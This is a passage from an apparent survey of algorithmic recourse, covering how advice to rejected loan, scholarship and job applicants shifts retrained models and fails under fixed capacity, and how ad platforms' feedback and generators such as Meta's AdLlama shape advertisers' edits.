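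The study compared five methods of generating advice, including Wachter and colleagues' original one. Two of the others, REVISE and CLUE, first learn what typical data look like and then search for changes that produce profiles resembling real people. The classifiers were logistic regression, a neural network and an ensemble of five neural networks. The data were four synthetic datasets of 1,000 points each and balanced samples of 5,000 records from three real datasets, two about credit and one about Californian house prices.

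Both the data and the models shifted by statistically significant amounts in most settings. The shifts appeared within a few rounds and grew over later rounds. On synthetic data with overlapping classes, the final model classified up to nearly 25% of individuals differently from the original model.

Altmeyer and colleagues measured accuracy with the F-score, which is high when a model accepts most of the qualified people and few others. On the overlapping data, the F-score fell by about 5 to 10 percentage points on average with REVISE and CLUE, and by more with the other methods. On the real data, the ensemble lost the most on a dataset of credit card defaults, where its score fell by more than 10 points on average. Logistic regression generally fared worst. When a clear gap separated the two classes, the models shifted but lost almost no accuracy.

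The researchers calculated these F-scores on test data that they left unchanged throughout. The losses therefore measure how much worse the final model classifies people like the original applicants, but not how accurately it classifies current applicants, most of whom have followed advice.

The results also depend on assuming that anyone who successfully carries out the advice truly belongs to the accepted class from then on, which Altmeyer and colleagues list as a limitation. The next model is trained on data that labels these people as successes, whether or not the change would have made them successful. The simulations include no causal model, so they cannot distinguish improvement from gaming.

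This labelling moves the decision boundary towards the rejected class. Wachter and colleagues' method moves people just past the boundary, so the data then contain successes where there used to be few. Angela (2022), in *The endogenous dynamics induced by Algorithmic Recourse*, a bachelor's thesis from the same group, shows this shift in plots from before and after 20 rounds. Because the boundary has moved, the next people to receive advice have less to change. Angela points out that some people whom the model rejected at first could eventually be accepted without having done anything.

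For a bank, this would mean lending to more people who are less creditworthy on average. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that an institution facing such costs might stop offering recourse, which would hurt later applicants. They call these effects external costs, a term from economics, because the person who follows the advice does not bear them. They propose that advice should jointly minimise the gap between the model's prediction and the desired outcome, the person's own cost, and the cost to everyone else.

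They tried three ways of doing this:

- Ask for a higher score than acceptance requires, so that people end up further from the boundary.
- Penalise changes that the current model would find hard to fit if the person counted as a success. They call this ClaPROAR.
- Pull people towards the average profile of the accepted class. They call this the Gravitational method.

On the synthetic data, all three reduced the shifts at least as well as REVISE and CLUE, and combining them with those methods helped further. ClaPROAR reduced the loss of accuracy on two of the three real datasets, but most of the other benefits on real data were small, possibly because a smaller share of people had moved than in the synthetic experiments.

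All three approaches require larger changes from people who follow the advice. They also make the assumption about labels less distorting, because someone who looks like a typical accepted person is more plausibly a success than someone at the boundary. But if a person has only gamed the model, moving her further does not make the label true, and the experiments did not test that case.

### When the model labels its own applicants

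Simulations with a different labelling rule find that standards become stricter. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users*, suppose that an institution can accept only k people in each round. Each round has four steps:

1. The system draws N people from a mixture of the previous round's data and the original population.
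2. A random group of those whom the model rejects follow its advice.
3. The current model ranks everyone. The k people with the highest scores get the label 1, and the rest get 0.
4. The system trains the next model on these labels.

In step 3, each model learns to reproduce the previous model's ranking, so the step doesn't use true qualifications. Liu and colleagues say that one model has a "higher standard" than another if it gives the same population a lower average score.

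They prove that if at least one person who followed advice gets into the top k, a stricter model exists that classifies the new data more accurately. The new entrant displaces someone else and raises the score of the last person accepted. They also argue that people who follow advice and still miss the top k make the next model stricter, because it learns to label their improved profiles 0. When someone who followed advice replaces an accepted person, ordinary training can make the model stricter or more lenient, depending on the two people's features. The theory therefore supports a tendency towards higher standards but doesn't rule out lower ones.

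Liu and colleagues tested logistic regression and a small neural network on one synthetic dataset and two credit datasets, with k set to half of N. They kept a test set from the original population to see how each new model would classify people who had not followed any advice. At first, the models accepted about half of these people. After some rounds, most models accepted almost none of them, and none accepted more than about 20%.

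Many people who had followed the advice were rejected by the next model. Liu and colleagues proposed two remedies. Fair-top-k accepts people partly at random instead of strictly in order of score, and favours those with unusual profiles, so applicants who made the same change cannot take all the places. It also removes some high-scoring rejected people from the training data. Dynamic Continual Learning discourages changes to the parameters that were important in recent rounds when each new model is trained. This restraint is stronger when the previous round's accepted and rejected groups were hard to tell apart.

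The table compares ordinary retraining with the two remedies combined. Cost is the average effort, on the researchers' own scale, of people who followed advice. Failure is the share of those people whom the next model rejected.

| | Cost, ordinary | Cost, remedies | Failure, ordinary | Failure, remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, synthetic | 0.60 | 0.15 | 32% | 41% |
| Logistic regression, Credit | 0.98 | 0.42 | 34% | 43% |
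| Logistic regression, UCI credit | 0.75 | 0.18 | 31% | 45% |
| Neural network, synthetic | 1.46 | 0.61 | 65% | 53% |
| Neural network, Credit | 1.24 | 0.26 | 46% | 47% |
| Neural network, UCI credit | 1.22 | 0.40 | 49% | 58% |

The remedies reduced the effort needed to follow the advice by between 57% and 79%, but the advice failed more often in five of the six cases. Liu and colleagues describe this as a known trade-off between effort and reliability. A person might accept a higher risk of failure for a quarter of the effort, but she would need to know the risk. When there were places for fewer than about 30% of people, standards rose under every method the researchers tried.

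Liu and colleagues also report that balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on accepted and on rejected people, stayed at about 90% with Fair-top-k. They measured accuracy against labels that the system itself had assigned, so the figure reflects consistency from round to round. Ordinary retraining of the neural network scored even better in the later rounds. They attribute this to the model becoming so strict before round 20 that it rejected nearly everyone in the test set and had little left to change.

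### Why standards loosen in some simulations and tighten in others

An invented example reproduces both results with the same people. Ten applicants have scores from 1 to 10, and a firm accepts those above 5.5. It advises the applicants with scores of 4 and 5, who each do just enough to reach 5.6. The firm then sets its new cutoff halfway between the highest score recorded as a failure and the lowest recorded as a success.

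Under Altmeyer and colleagues' rule, both newcomers count as successes. The highest failing score is now 3 and the lowest successful score is 5.6, so the cutoff falls to 4.3. Under Liu and colleagues' rule with five places, the applicants scoring 6 to 10 fill all five, so both newcomers count as failures. The cutoff rises to 5.8, and the refitted model rejects the two people who followed the advice. Neither calculation uses any information about whether the two became better at the job.

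The size of the change depends on who is in the population. Altmeyer and colleagues add nobody new, so people who follow the advice leave a gap just below the boundary, and the boundary can move into it. If two new applicants with scores of 4 and 5 arrived and counted as failures, the cutoff in the example would fall only to 5.3. Liu and colleagues draw people from the original population in every round and report that standards rose more when these people made up a larger share.

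The two sets of simulations also gave different results for advice that aims well past the boundary. Altmeyer and colleagues found that it keeps the model more stable. Liu and colleagues found that it failed less often for those who followed it but raised the standard for everyone who came later. Someone who reaches a very high score fits in among the existing successes when the number of acceptances can grow. But if that number is fixed, she takes another person's place, and the next model is trained on data that labels that person a failure.

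If the firm records true outcomes, the direction in which retraining shifts the model depends on whether the advice led people to improve or to game the model. In König and colleagues' single round of retraining, people who had gamed the model lowered the scores of the profiles they moved into. In the one-feature example, gaming lowers the slope, so each unit of GitHub activity counts for less, while real improvement leaves the slope unchanged.

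An employer that trains its model on its own past hiring decisions closely resembles the case Liu and colleagues studied, especially if it has a fixed number of jobs. A lender usually has better information, because it finds out whether the people it accepted repaid, although it learns nothing about those it rejected. But defaults take time to appear. If a lender refits its model six months after giving advice, most borrowers who got a loan by gaming the model may still be paying on time, so their records will look like successes. The lender's standard could loosen at first, as in Altmeyer and colleagues' simulations, and tighten only once the defaults appear.

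## Why advice fails when places are limited

If a firm can accept only a fixed number of people, its advice can fail without any gaming or retraining, because the cutoff rises as applicants improve.

### One hundred applicants and forty places

Suppose 100 people apply for 40 one-year scholarships, and their scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The university accepts everyone who scores 61 or more. It sets the cutoff at 60.5, halfway between the lowest accepted score and the highest rejected one, and advises all 60 rejected applicants to reach it. A year later, all 60 have raised their scores to exactly 60.5. The 40 scholarship holders reapply with their old scores, which are all higher, so none of the 60 gets a scholarship. The same rule now puts the cutoff at 60.75.

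The 60 would do better to aim higher, because each of them who gets in has to overtake one of the original 40. If they all reach 80.5, they overtake the 20 holders who scored between 61 and 80. That opens 20 places for 60 people with identical scores, so each would have a one-in-three chance in a lottery. If they all reach 100.5, they overtake all 40 holders, but 60 people still compete for 40 places. Whatever the advice, at most 40 of the 60 can succeed. In general, if the firm accepts a share α of all applicants, with α below one half, at most a fraction α/(1 − α) of the rejected people can get in.

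| Who follows the advice | Target score | Total points gained | Scholarships won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 60.5 | 1,800 | 0 |
| All 60 | 80.5 | 3,000 | 20 |
| All 60 | 100.5 | 4,200 | 40 |
| Only the 20 closest to the cutoff | 80.5 | 600 | 20 |

In many settings, successful applicants leave and new people take their place. Suppose the 40 successful applicants leave and 40 newcomers arrive with the same spread of scores as the original applicants. About 16 of the newcomers will score above 60.5, which leaves 24 places for the 60 people who followed the advice, so 40% of those people succeed. If only 24 people had followed the advice, all of them would have got in and the cutoff would have stayed the same. The advice to reach the old cutoff is therefore reliable only if the number of people who follow it stays below a limit, which depends on the newcomers.

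The usual methods don't account for this because they find the best change for each person separately. *Collective Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes the resulting crowding at the boundary as a tragedy of the commons, and compares it to the traffic caused by a navigation app that sends every driver down the same quick road.

The example favours the advice in one respect, because it assumes that the 40 scholarship holders do nothing to defend their places. In *Strategic Ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) let all applicants choose how hard to work while taking account of everyone else's effort. A person's score is the product of one factor for skill and another for effort, and effort is equally hard for everyone. They prove that each person's chance of admission ends up the same as before anyone made an effort. The higher scores may still benefit society, which their model allows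 for, but applicants as a group have done extra work for the same number of places. Admitting people partly at random reduces the pressure to work, though the school then gets lower-scoring students.

### Competing with other advised people and with newcomers

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated such a competition over 50 rounds. The simulation starts with 100 people and has 10 places in every round. The 10 people with the highest scores take the places and leave. The others receive advice on how to reach the latest cutoff, and some act on it before the next round, when 8 to 12 newcomers join. A rejected person therefore competes with other people who followed the advice and with newcomers who may score above the cutoff without advice.

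The researchers varied the number of newcomers, how easily people could act on the advice and how they responded to it. In the simplest version, people either move exactly to the recommended profile or do nothing. In the others, they may fall short of it or exceed it, and in one of these, people close to the cutoff are also more likely to act.

Fonseca and colleagues measured "recourse reliability", the share of people reaching the previous round's cutoff who were then accepted. In the simplest version, reliability tended to fall over time in every setting. It was close to zero when rejected people had about an even chance or better of acting in each round and at least nine newcomers arrived.

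Rough arithmetic shows why. The first round leaves 90 rejected people. If half of them move exactly to the cutoff, 45 people tie for at most 10 places, and more than three-quarters of them fail. Those who fail are still at the cutoff in the next round, when others join them. Eventually, nearly all 90 are competing for 10 places. In most of these runs, the cutoff hardly moved because so many people were tied on it, so a firm monitoring only its cutoff would have had no warning.

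When people could fall short or overshoot, reliability often swung widely from round to round. If people also acted with the same likelihood whatever their distance from the cutoff, the cutoff fell whenever there were fewer newcomers than places. A falling cutoff makes the advice reliable, but people then do more than they needed to. Fonseca and colleagues found that the cutoff rarely stayed stable in any version and that only a small set of conditions produced reliable advice. (Their summary says that reliability falls as advice becomes harder to follow. By their own definition of that setting, it falls as advice becomes easier to follow, which also fits the arithmetic.)

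The researchers invented the applicants and their behaviour and trained the scoring model on random labels, so its scores didn't measure anyone's ability. This matters little for a study of competition, which depends only on how people rank. The assumed share of rejected people who act on the advice matters more, because the crowd at the cutoff takes much longer to form if only a few act in each round.

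### Longer waits for people who start further behind

Someone who needs several rounds to reach the cutoff faces new competitors in each one. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two students, Anne and Dawn, who apply to a gifted programme. Anne starts just below the cutoff, improves a great deal and gets in on her next attempt. Dawn starts much lower and improves greatly each time, but is rejected three more times.

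They adapted the earlier simulation to two groups. It starts with 1,000 people, and each of its 20 rounds adds 100 newcomers and has 100 places. Strong applicants start with the same average features in both groups, but weaker applicants start further behind in the disadvantaged group. The table covers the case where both groups put in the same effort on average, and includes only people who were rejected at first and later accepted. The gap is the difference between the two groups' weaker applicants in average starting features, in standard deviations.

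| Gap at the start | Effort per success, disadvantaged relative to advantaged | Extra rounds needed | Relative effort with places filled by group | Extra rounds with places filled by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.01 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.2 | 1.13 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.6 | 1.21 | 0.0 |

When the gap between the groups was widest, each success took members of the disadvantaged group 64% more effort and 1.6 more rounds than it took the others. The selection rule still passed demographic parity, a common fairness test that compares the share of each group that is accepted. When the disadvantaged group worked twice as hard, its members succeeded in about the same time as the others, but each success still took 1.6 times the effort.

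Bell and colleagues propose that the firm fill its places separately within each group, in proportion to the group's size. This remedy, shown in the last two columns of the table, removes almost all of the difference in waiting time and most of the difference in effort. It works less well when the disadvantaged group works twice as hard. Relative effort then rises slightly at the widest gap, from 1.61 to 1.67, although the paper's text describes an improvement. Effort probably rises because people compete only with members of their own group, who are also working hard. The firm also has to reject some people who score higher than others it accepts, and Bell and colleagues leave the study of this drawback to future work.

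### Learning which score to recommend

The scholarship example suggests recommending a score above the old cutoff, but the right score depends on how many people will reach it. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to find that score by trial and error. The paper calls advice durable if it stays valid for a set number of rounds, T, so that people have time to carry it out.

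The program learns in a simulation that starts with 20 applicants. Each round has 9 places and brings 10 new applicants. People may give up, especially after several failures or when the target is far away. They may also fail to make a recommended change, or wait before applying again.

In each round, the program observes the current applicants' features. It also has a record of everyone rejected in the last T rounds, including their features when they last applied, the advice they received, and when and how often they have applied. It cannot observe what people have changed until they reapply.

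One part of the program then sets a single target score for everyone rejected in that round. A second part finds changes that would bring each person to that score, favouring features that past attempts suggest are easier to change. It receives a higher reward when the changes lead to the target score and take little effort.

Two measures determine the reward for the part of the program that chooses the target. Reliability is the share of people who carried out the advice, reapplied within T rounds and were accepted. Feasibility is the share of recently rejected people who return having fully carried out the advice. Without feasibility, the program could score well by recommending changes so difficult that almost nobody returned to compete.

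The standard approach, which recommends the latest cutoff, was only about 40% reliable with Ustun and colleagues' method of finding changes. Another method for comparison adds a fixed safety margin to the latest cutoff. When Ceccon and colleagues adjusted the methods so that each was about 95% reliable, their feasibility was:

| | Advice valid for one round | Advice valid for five rounds |
|---|---|---|
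| Learned target, learned changes | 71% | 45% |
| Learned target, Ustun and colleagues' changes | 63% | 42% |
| Latest cutoff plus a fixed margin | 57% | 36% |

The learned target does better than a fixed margin partly because it can go down. In one run, the program predicted less competition and recommended a score of 0.60, below the latest cutoff of 0.63, and everyone who reached 0.60 was accepted. Advice that stays valid longer requires harder changes, so fewer people manage them. In a simulation where all changes were more difficult, the best one-round figure fell from 71% to 30%.

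Ceccon and colleagues also ran a simulation with applicants modelled on the German Credit data. Reliability rose from 43% with the standard approach to 89% with theirs, while feasibility fell from 78% to 40%. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly the share of rejected people who followed the advice and got in, which is 34% for the standard approach and 36% for the new one. The new approach therefore hardly increased the number of successes, as expected with a fixed number of places. But the share of people who followed the advice in full and were still rejected fell from about 44% to 4%.

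This is a real benefit, but the figures probably overstate it. Under the new method, 60% of rejected people do not return having followed the advice, compared with 22% under the standard approach. Some will have given up at once, but others will have worked towards a difficult target and fallen short, and neither measure counts their effort.

### Choosing whom to advise

Jabbari adds another choice, which is whether to advise a person at all. For each rejected person, the policy decides whether to give advice and what score to recommend, as long as she can reach that score within an effort budget B. Everyone who receives advice is assumed to follow it. The firm then recomputes the cutoff so that it accepts the same share of people as before, with a lottery among those tied on it. The aim is to minimise

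C − λV

where C is the average effort across all the people rejected at first, V is the share of them who are accepted in the end, and λ sets how much effort a success is worth.

The difficulty is that V depends on the new cutoff, which depends on the advice. Jabbari's algorithm replaces the yes-or-no decision with a probability of acceptance that rises smoothly with the score, and requires these probabilities to add up to the number of places. Suppose slightly higher targets would add two expected acceptances at the current cutoff, and raising the cutoff by 0.01 would remove four. The cutoff then has to rise by 0.005 to keep the total the same. The algorithm repeats this calculation whenever it adjusts the policy, so it accounts for the competition its advice creates.

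Jabbari tested the method on four real and two synthetic datasets. Most tests had places for 40% of people, as in the scholarship example, so no policy could help more than about two-thirds of those rejected. Following advice to reach the old cutoff took effort but led to barely more acceptances than no advice.

A larger effort budget made success more likely. On ACSIncome, a dataset of Californian census records, raising the budget from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the success rate from 9.6% to 51.4%. Average effort, measured as a distance between standardised features, rose from 0.05 to 1.11. But with the larger budget, giving the same target score to everyone who could reach it produced a similar success rate with an average effort of 0.61.

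This result is surprising because a fully flexible personalised policy could always copy the common target. The extra effort must therefore come from how the algorithm searches or from the limited set of policies it can choose. Jabbari suggests that overfitting may be part of the cause, and notes that the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy. In other tests, personalised targets produced the highest success rates but often required people to use nearly the whole budget.

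Choosing whom to advise was more clearly useful. On one synthetic dataset, Jabbari kept the learned targets but gave advice to everyone who could reach them. Average effort rose from 0.148 to 0.223, but the success rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Nearly all the extra effort came from people who were not accepted.

The policies assume that everyone follows the advice, so Jabbari also tested what happens when some people ignore it. On the German Credit data, the success rate fell from 31.2% when all the advised people acted to 20.9% when half did. Average effort halved, from 0.493 to 0.246, but the success rate fell by only about a third because those who acted had fewer competitors.

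The policies treated men and women differently. On Adult, another dataset of census records, the policy advised 83.9% of the rejected men who could reach the old cutoff within the budget, but only 66.7% of the rejected women who could. Compared with giving no advice, the success rate rose by 23.1 percentage points among rejected men and 11.4 points among rejected women. The difference in who received advice is too small to explain why women gained only about half as much. A smaller share of rejected women may have been able to reach the old cutoff, or the women who received advice may have succeeded less often.

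### Rationing advice or wasting effort

An obvious objection to selective advice is that it limits access to information as well as places. A woman in the Adult data whom the policy passes over is rejected and not told what would have changed the decision, even though she could have reached the old cutoff. Jabbari acknowledges that the objective does not account for equity and that selecting recipients may distribute opportunities unequally.

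The objection is stronger if the firm selects people for its own benefit. Jabbari assumes that the firm wants to help those it rejected. Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, instead assume that a lender cares only about its gains from good loans and losses from bad ones. In their model, advice leads some people to improve, but it also reveals profiles that others can fake. The lender often does best by withholding advice from most of the people it rejects, and the burden often falls more heavily on disadvantaged groups. This lender withholds advice to prevent gaming, not to manage limited places, but a firm allowed to be selective for one reason could use that permission for the other.

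The argument against advising everyone is that it wastes effort. In the scholarship example, advising all 60 people to reach 80.5 takes 3,000 points of improvement to win 20 scholarships, while advising only the closest 20 wins the same number with 600. The other 40 are spared 2,400 points of work that would not have increased the number of scholarships, but each loses the one-in-three chance they would have had in the lottery. The least wasteful policy would also choose people like Anne, who were already close to acceptance, over people like Dawn. And improvement can be worth having without a scholarship, so some of the 3,000 points may not be wasted.

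Bell and colleagues know of no public dataset from a real recourse system, but a field experiment in Denmark tested a similar question. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, which involved about 92,000 people receiving unemployment benefits. Some received personalised information about vacancies, suggestions of other suitable occupations, or both, on a website they had to visit every week. The researchers randomly varied the share of job seekers in each region who received this advice.

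Where fewer than half of job seekers received the advice, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. (The researchers' short summary, IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, puts the gain at more than 5%.) Where more than three-quarters received it, recipients did about as well as people without it. Altmann and colleagues attribute this to recipients applying for similar jobs and crowding one another out. They found no sign that the advice harmed people who didn't receive it, and suggest limiting the scale of such programmes and advising those who benefit most.

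This supports the reply, but the website told people where to apply, not how to change themselves. Job seekers who got no advice could also look for vacancies on their own, whereas people rejected by a secret model have few other ways to learn what would change its decision.

Sending people to different places can avoid some of the competition. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, imagine a central planner, which competing lenders do not have, who matches rejected borrowers with several lenders of limited capacity. If every borrower pursues the lender that is easiest to satisfy, that lender runs out of loans while others still have some. The planner can send some borrowers to lenders that require slightly more effort, so that more borrowers succeed. If there are fewer loans than borrowers, however, some must still go without, and minimising total effort tends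 to leave out those who would find the changes hardest. Khotanlou and colleagues therefore add a version that gives more weight to the worst-off but is somewhat less efficient overall.

Fonseca and colleagues propose advising everyone but stating the odds, such as the chance of acceptance for a person who makes certain changes by a certain date. Each person can then decide whether to act. But the odds depend on how many people act, which depends on the odds they are given. If the university tells all 60 rejected applicants that reaching 80.5 brings a one-in-three chance, and 40 decide it is not worth the work, the other 20 will all get in.

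## Advertisers and publishers who edit content to suit a ranking model

Like the scholarship applicants, online advertisers compete for limited places, but they can try again the same day instead of waiting a year. A platform such as Google or Facebook uses a model to decide which ads to show, gives advertisers feedback on their ads and suggests edits. Viewers then click on the edited ads or ignore them, and the platform trains later models on these responses. Publishers who want search engines to show or cite their pages are in a similar position.

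### How an ad gets its place

Google runs an auction whenever someone searches. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors that determine an ad's score in the auction:

- the bid, which is the most the advertiser will pay for a click
- the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to
- minimum scores for appearing at all
- the competition in that auction
- the context of the search, such as the person's location and device
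- the expected effect of extras such as a phone number or more links

Quality includes the expected click-through rate, the chance that someone who sees the ad will click on it.

In Google's simplified example, seven advertisers have scores of 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. An ad needs a score of at least 0 to appear and at least 40 to appear above the search results, so two ads appear at the top, two lower down and three not at all. Advertisers can raise their scores by bidding more or improving their ads, and those with better ads often pay less per click.

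Google's page gives no formula for combining the factors. A common simplification multiplies the bid by the predicted click rate. An ad with a $1 bid and a predicted rate of 4% is then worth 4 cents each time it appears, so it beats an ad with a $1.50 bid and a rate of 2%, which is worth 3 cents. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta's auctions combine the bid, the likelihood that the viewer will engage with the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance.

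### The feedback advertisers receive

Google gives advertisers a Quality Score from 1 to 10 for each keyword, a search term they want their ads to appear for. Google's *About Quality Score for search campaigns* lists three components of the score: the expected click rate, the ad's relevance to the search, and the usefulness of the page it links to. Google rates each component as above average, average or below average by comparing it with those of other advertisers whose ads appeared for exactly the same search in the last 90 days, so nobody's rating would rise if every advertiser improved equally.

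Google's *Five ways to use Quality Score to improve your performance* suggests fixes for each low rating. An advertiser with a low expected click rate could mention a benefit such as free delivery, and one with low relevance could match her wording more closely to search terms.

A second rating, Ad Strength, appears while the advertiser is still writing the ad. According to Google's *About Ad Strength for responsive search ads*, the rating goes up to "Excellent", comes with a list of actions that would raise it, and is recalculated after every edit. Google encourages advertisers to supply up to 15 headlines and 4 descriptions, include popular keywords and add at least six extra links.

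Meta's ad relevance diagnostics compare an ad with others that competed for the same audience. AdYogi's *Ad Relevance Diagnostics consider 3 metrics to determine the Ad's Relevance*, a third-party support page, lists separate rankings for quality, engagement and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants). The quality ranking shows advertisers whether a weak ad is in the bottom 35%, 20% or 10%. It takes into account how often people hid the ad and whether it looked like clickbait.

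This feedback offers less assurance of a different outcome than a counterfactual explanation does. Google tells advertisers that Quality Score is not an input to the auction and advises them not to try to optimise it. Ad Strength does not directly affect whether an ad can appear, so an advertiser could raise both ratings without moving up the page.

Google's ads liaison, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, said that regression analyses had identified the four categories in Ad Strength as leading to better performance. Such regressions find what successful ads had in common in the past. Having more headlines may help an ad succeed, since Google can match more combinations to more searches. It may also be a sign of a careful advertiser who would have done well with fewer. GoDataFeed's *using ad relevance diagnostics to improve your facebook ads* quotes a similar warning from Facebook that high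 relevance goes with high performance but is "not always the reason" for it.

Google reports that advertisers who raise their Ad Strength from "Poor" to "Excellent" get 15% more conversions on average, based on internal data from six days in August 2025. Google's page does not describe a randomised comparison. Advertisers who rewrite their headlines may also improve their prices or websites, so the figure does not show how much of the increase came from the advice.

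### A copied phrase

Suppose a shoe shop's ad has a below-average expected click rate. The shop follows Google's suggestion and adds "free delivery" to its headline. Google shows the new version and records who clicks. It then trains its next click predictor on a log that includes this ad and many others whose owners received the same suggestion.

An invented example shows what the predictor could learn. A platform shows 1,000 ads equally often. Viewers click on the 500 good ads 6% of the time and the 500 weak ads 2% of the time. The phrase "free delivery" appears in 400 of the good ads and 100 of the weak ones but has no effect on clicks. Perhaps every shop delivers free, and careful advertisers are more likely to mention it. The platform suggests the phrase to advertisers with low click rates, so advertisers add it to the weak ads first.

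| | Ads with the phrase | Click rate | Ads without it | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 500 | 5.2% | 500 | 2.8% |
| After 200 weak ads add it | 700 | 4.3% | 300 | 3.3% |
| After all the weak ads have it | 900 | 3.8% | 100 | 6.0% |
| After every ad has it | 1,000 | 4.0% | 0 | – |

At first, ads with the phrase have a click rate 2.4 percentage points higher than ads without it. As more ads add the phrase, the gap shrinks to about one point and then reverses, because the only ads still without it are good ones. Once every ad has the phrase, a predictor can't use it to tell ads apart. The average click rate stays at 4% throughout.

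This hurts the 400 good ads that always had the phrase. If the predictor uses only the phrase, their predicted click rate falls from 5.2% to 3.8% once all the weak ads have copied it. With a $1 bid, the predicted value of each appearance then falls from 5.2 cents to 3.8 cents, although viewers click on these ads as often as before.

A phrase can lose its predictive value even if it increases clicks. Suppose "free delivery" adds one percentage point to the click rate of any ad. If its use spreads from half of the ads to all of them, the average click rate rises from 4.5% to 5%, but the phrase no longer helps distinguish good ads from weak ones. A feature's falling weight in a retrained model is therefore not enough to show that advertisers were gaming it.

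Real predictors use more than an ad's wording. *PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Pinterest uses to choose between versions of an ad, which considers how often people have clicked on each version. Click records would soon expose the weak ads in the example. But a newly edited ad has no record, so the platform has to rely on its content, and advertisers can make new edits whenever they like.

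Pinterest therefore chooses the highest-scoring version most of the time and a random alternative otherwise. This gives new versions a chance to be shown and produces less biased data. In the example, showing the same ad with and without "free delivery" would reveal that the phrase made no difference, because the advertiser and product would be the same.

### When clicks are the target

The feedback loop runs much faster for ads than for loans, because an advertiser can change a headline in a minute and see the clicks the same day. This lets a platform correct mistaken predictions sooner, but it also helps advertisers find and copy successful tricks.

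The more important difference is in what the model predicts. A lender wants repayment, and opening dummy credit card accounts does not produce it. An ad model predicts clicks, and a misleading headline may produce more of them. Such a headline counts as improvement in the sense used here if the platform cares about clicks, but as gaming if it cares about value to the viewer.

Google acknowledges the problem in its advice to advertisers, noting that an ad offering a free bow tie with luxury dress shoes may attract more clicks than one describing the shoes' craftsmanship, but fewer loyal customers. Meta's quality ranking takes into account whether users hide an ad and whether it uses clickbait, which suggests that Meta does not treat every click as a success either.

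Hao and colleagues measured a case in which ad clicks and a broader measure, the number of "successful sessions", moved in different directions. They tested three ways of choosing between versions of an ad on live Pinterest traffic, and compared them with Pinterest's previous practice of choosing by a simple rule for everyone. A session counted as successful if the user clicked on something, saved it or interacted socially, whether or not it was an ad.

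| Method | Ad click rate | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Small, fast model | +1.49% | −0.24% |
| Model from earlier work | +1.70% | −0.12% |
| PinDCO | +3.09% | +0.04% |

The two simpler methods increased ad clicks but reduced successful sessions. Hao and colleagues report no margins of error for these figures, and the changes in successful sessions are small. The measure of successful sessions also includes clicks, so it is only a slightly better guide to what users value than ad clicks are.

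One likely cause is the size of the images. Pinterest arranges its content in columns of fixed width, so a taller ad pushes everything below it down the page. PinDCO multiplies a version's score by

1 − tanh(k(r − 1))

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Here r is the version's height-to-width ratio divided by that of the original ad, and k sets the strength of the penalty. If k is 1, an image that is 20% taller loses about a fifth of its score. It would have to start with a score about 25% higher to beat an otherwise equal version of the original size.

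Among ads with several versions, the click rate rose by 9.5% with the penalty and 9.8% without it. The chosen images also became taller relative to their width, by 5.2% with the penalty and 7.2% without it. Some of the extra clicks therefore seem to have come from taller images taking space from other content. Hao and colleagues do not report successful sessions for the version without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on those sessions is an inference.

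### A text generator trained on clicks

Platforms can also write the edits themselves. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to write ads that get more clicks. An advertiser enters her own text, and the model suggests variations. She can select, edit or ignore them, and run up to five versions of the text.

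The training had two stages. Before Meta offered the tool, advertisers were already testing several texts for the same ad while keeping the image, title and intended audience the same. Jiang and colleagues turned these records into pairs and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click rate. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the generator so that it would write texts the reward model scored highly. For an original text x and a variation y, the generator's objective was to maximise the average of

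reward(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model) − α × length(y)

The second term keeps the generator close to the language model it started from. The generator also tended to write overlong ads, presumably because the reward model scored them higher, so the third term was necessary.

Comparing two texts for the same ad largely avoids the mistake in the "free delivery" example, because a careful advertiser's better product or website cannot explain why one of her texts beat another. The comparison is still not a perfect experiment, since Meta's delivery system may have shown the two texts to different people.

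Over ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or an earlier generator that imitated selected ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a little under 1% to about 13%, so the size of the improvement is quite uncertain.

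Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8. The number of separate ads did not change. Jiang and colleagues infer that advertisers were more willing to use AdLlama's suggestions. This is plausible, but they counted variations and did not ask advertisers what they thought.

The study compares two text generators, so it does not measure how much either helps an advertiser who would otherwise write alone. It uses clicks as a stand-in for purchases, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. The experiment also cannot show what would happen if every advertiser had AdLlama. The extra clicks did not come from an advertiser's ads appearing more often, because the total number of appearances did not change. But someone who clicks on one ad may ignore the next. If so, some of the gain came from other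 advertisers and would disappear if they all used AdLlama.

### How generators automate the response

An advertiser who receives a suggestion such as "make your offer more compelling" still has to think of something to write. If a text generator writes it for her, she only has to select a suggestion. As the best-response model would predict, more advertisers are likely to respond when it takes less effort, and their responses are likely to be similar because the same generator writes for all of them.

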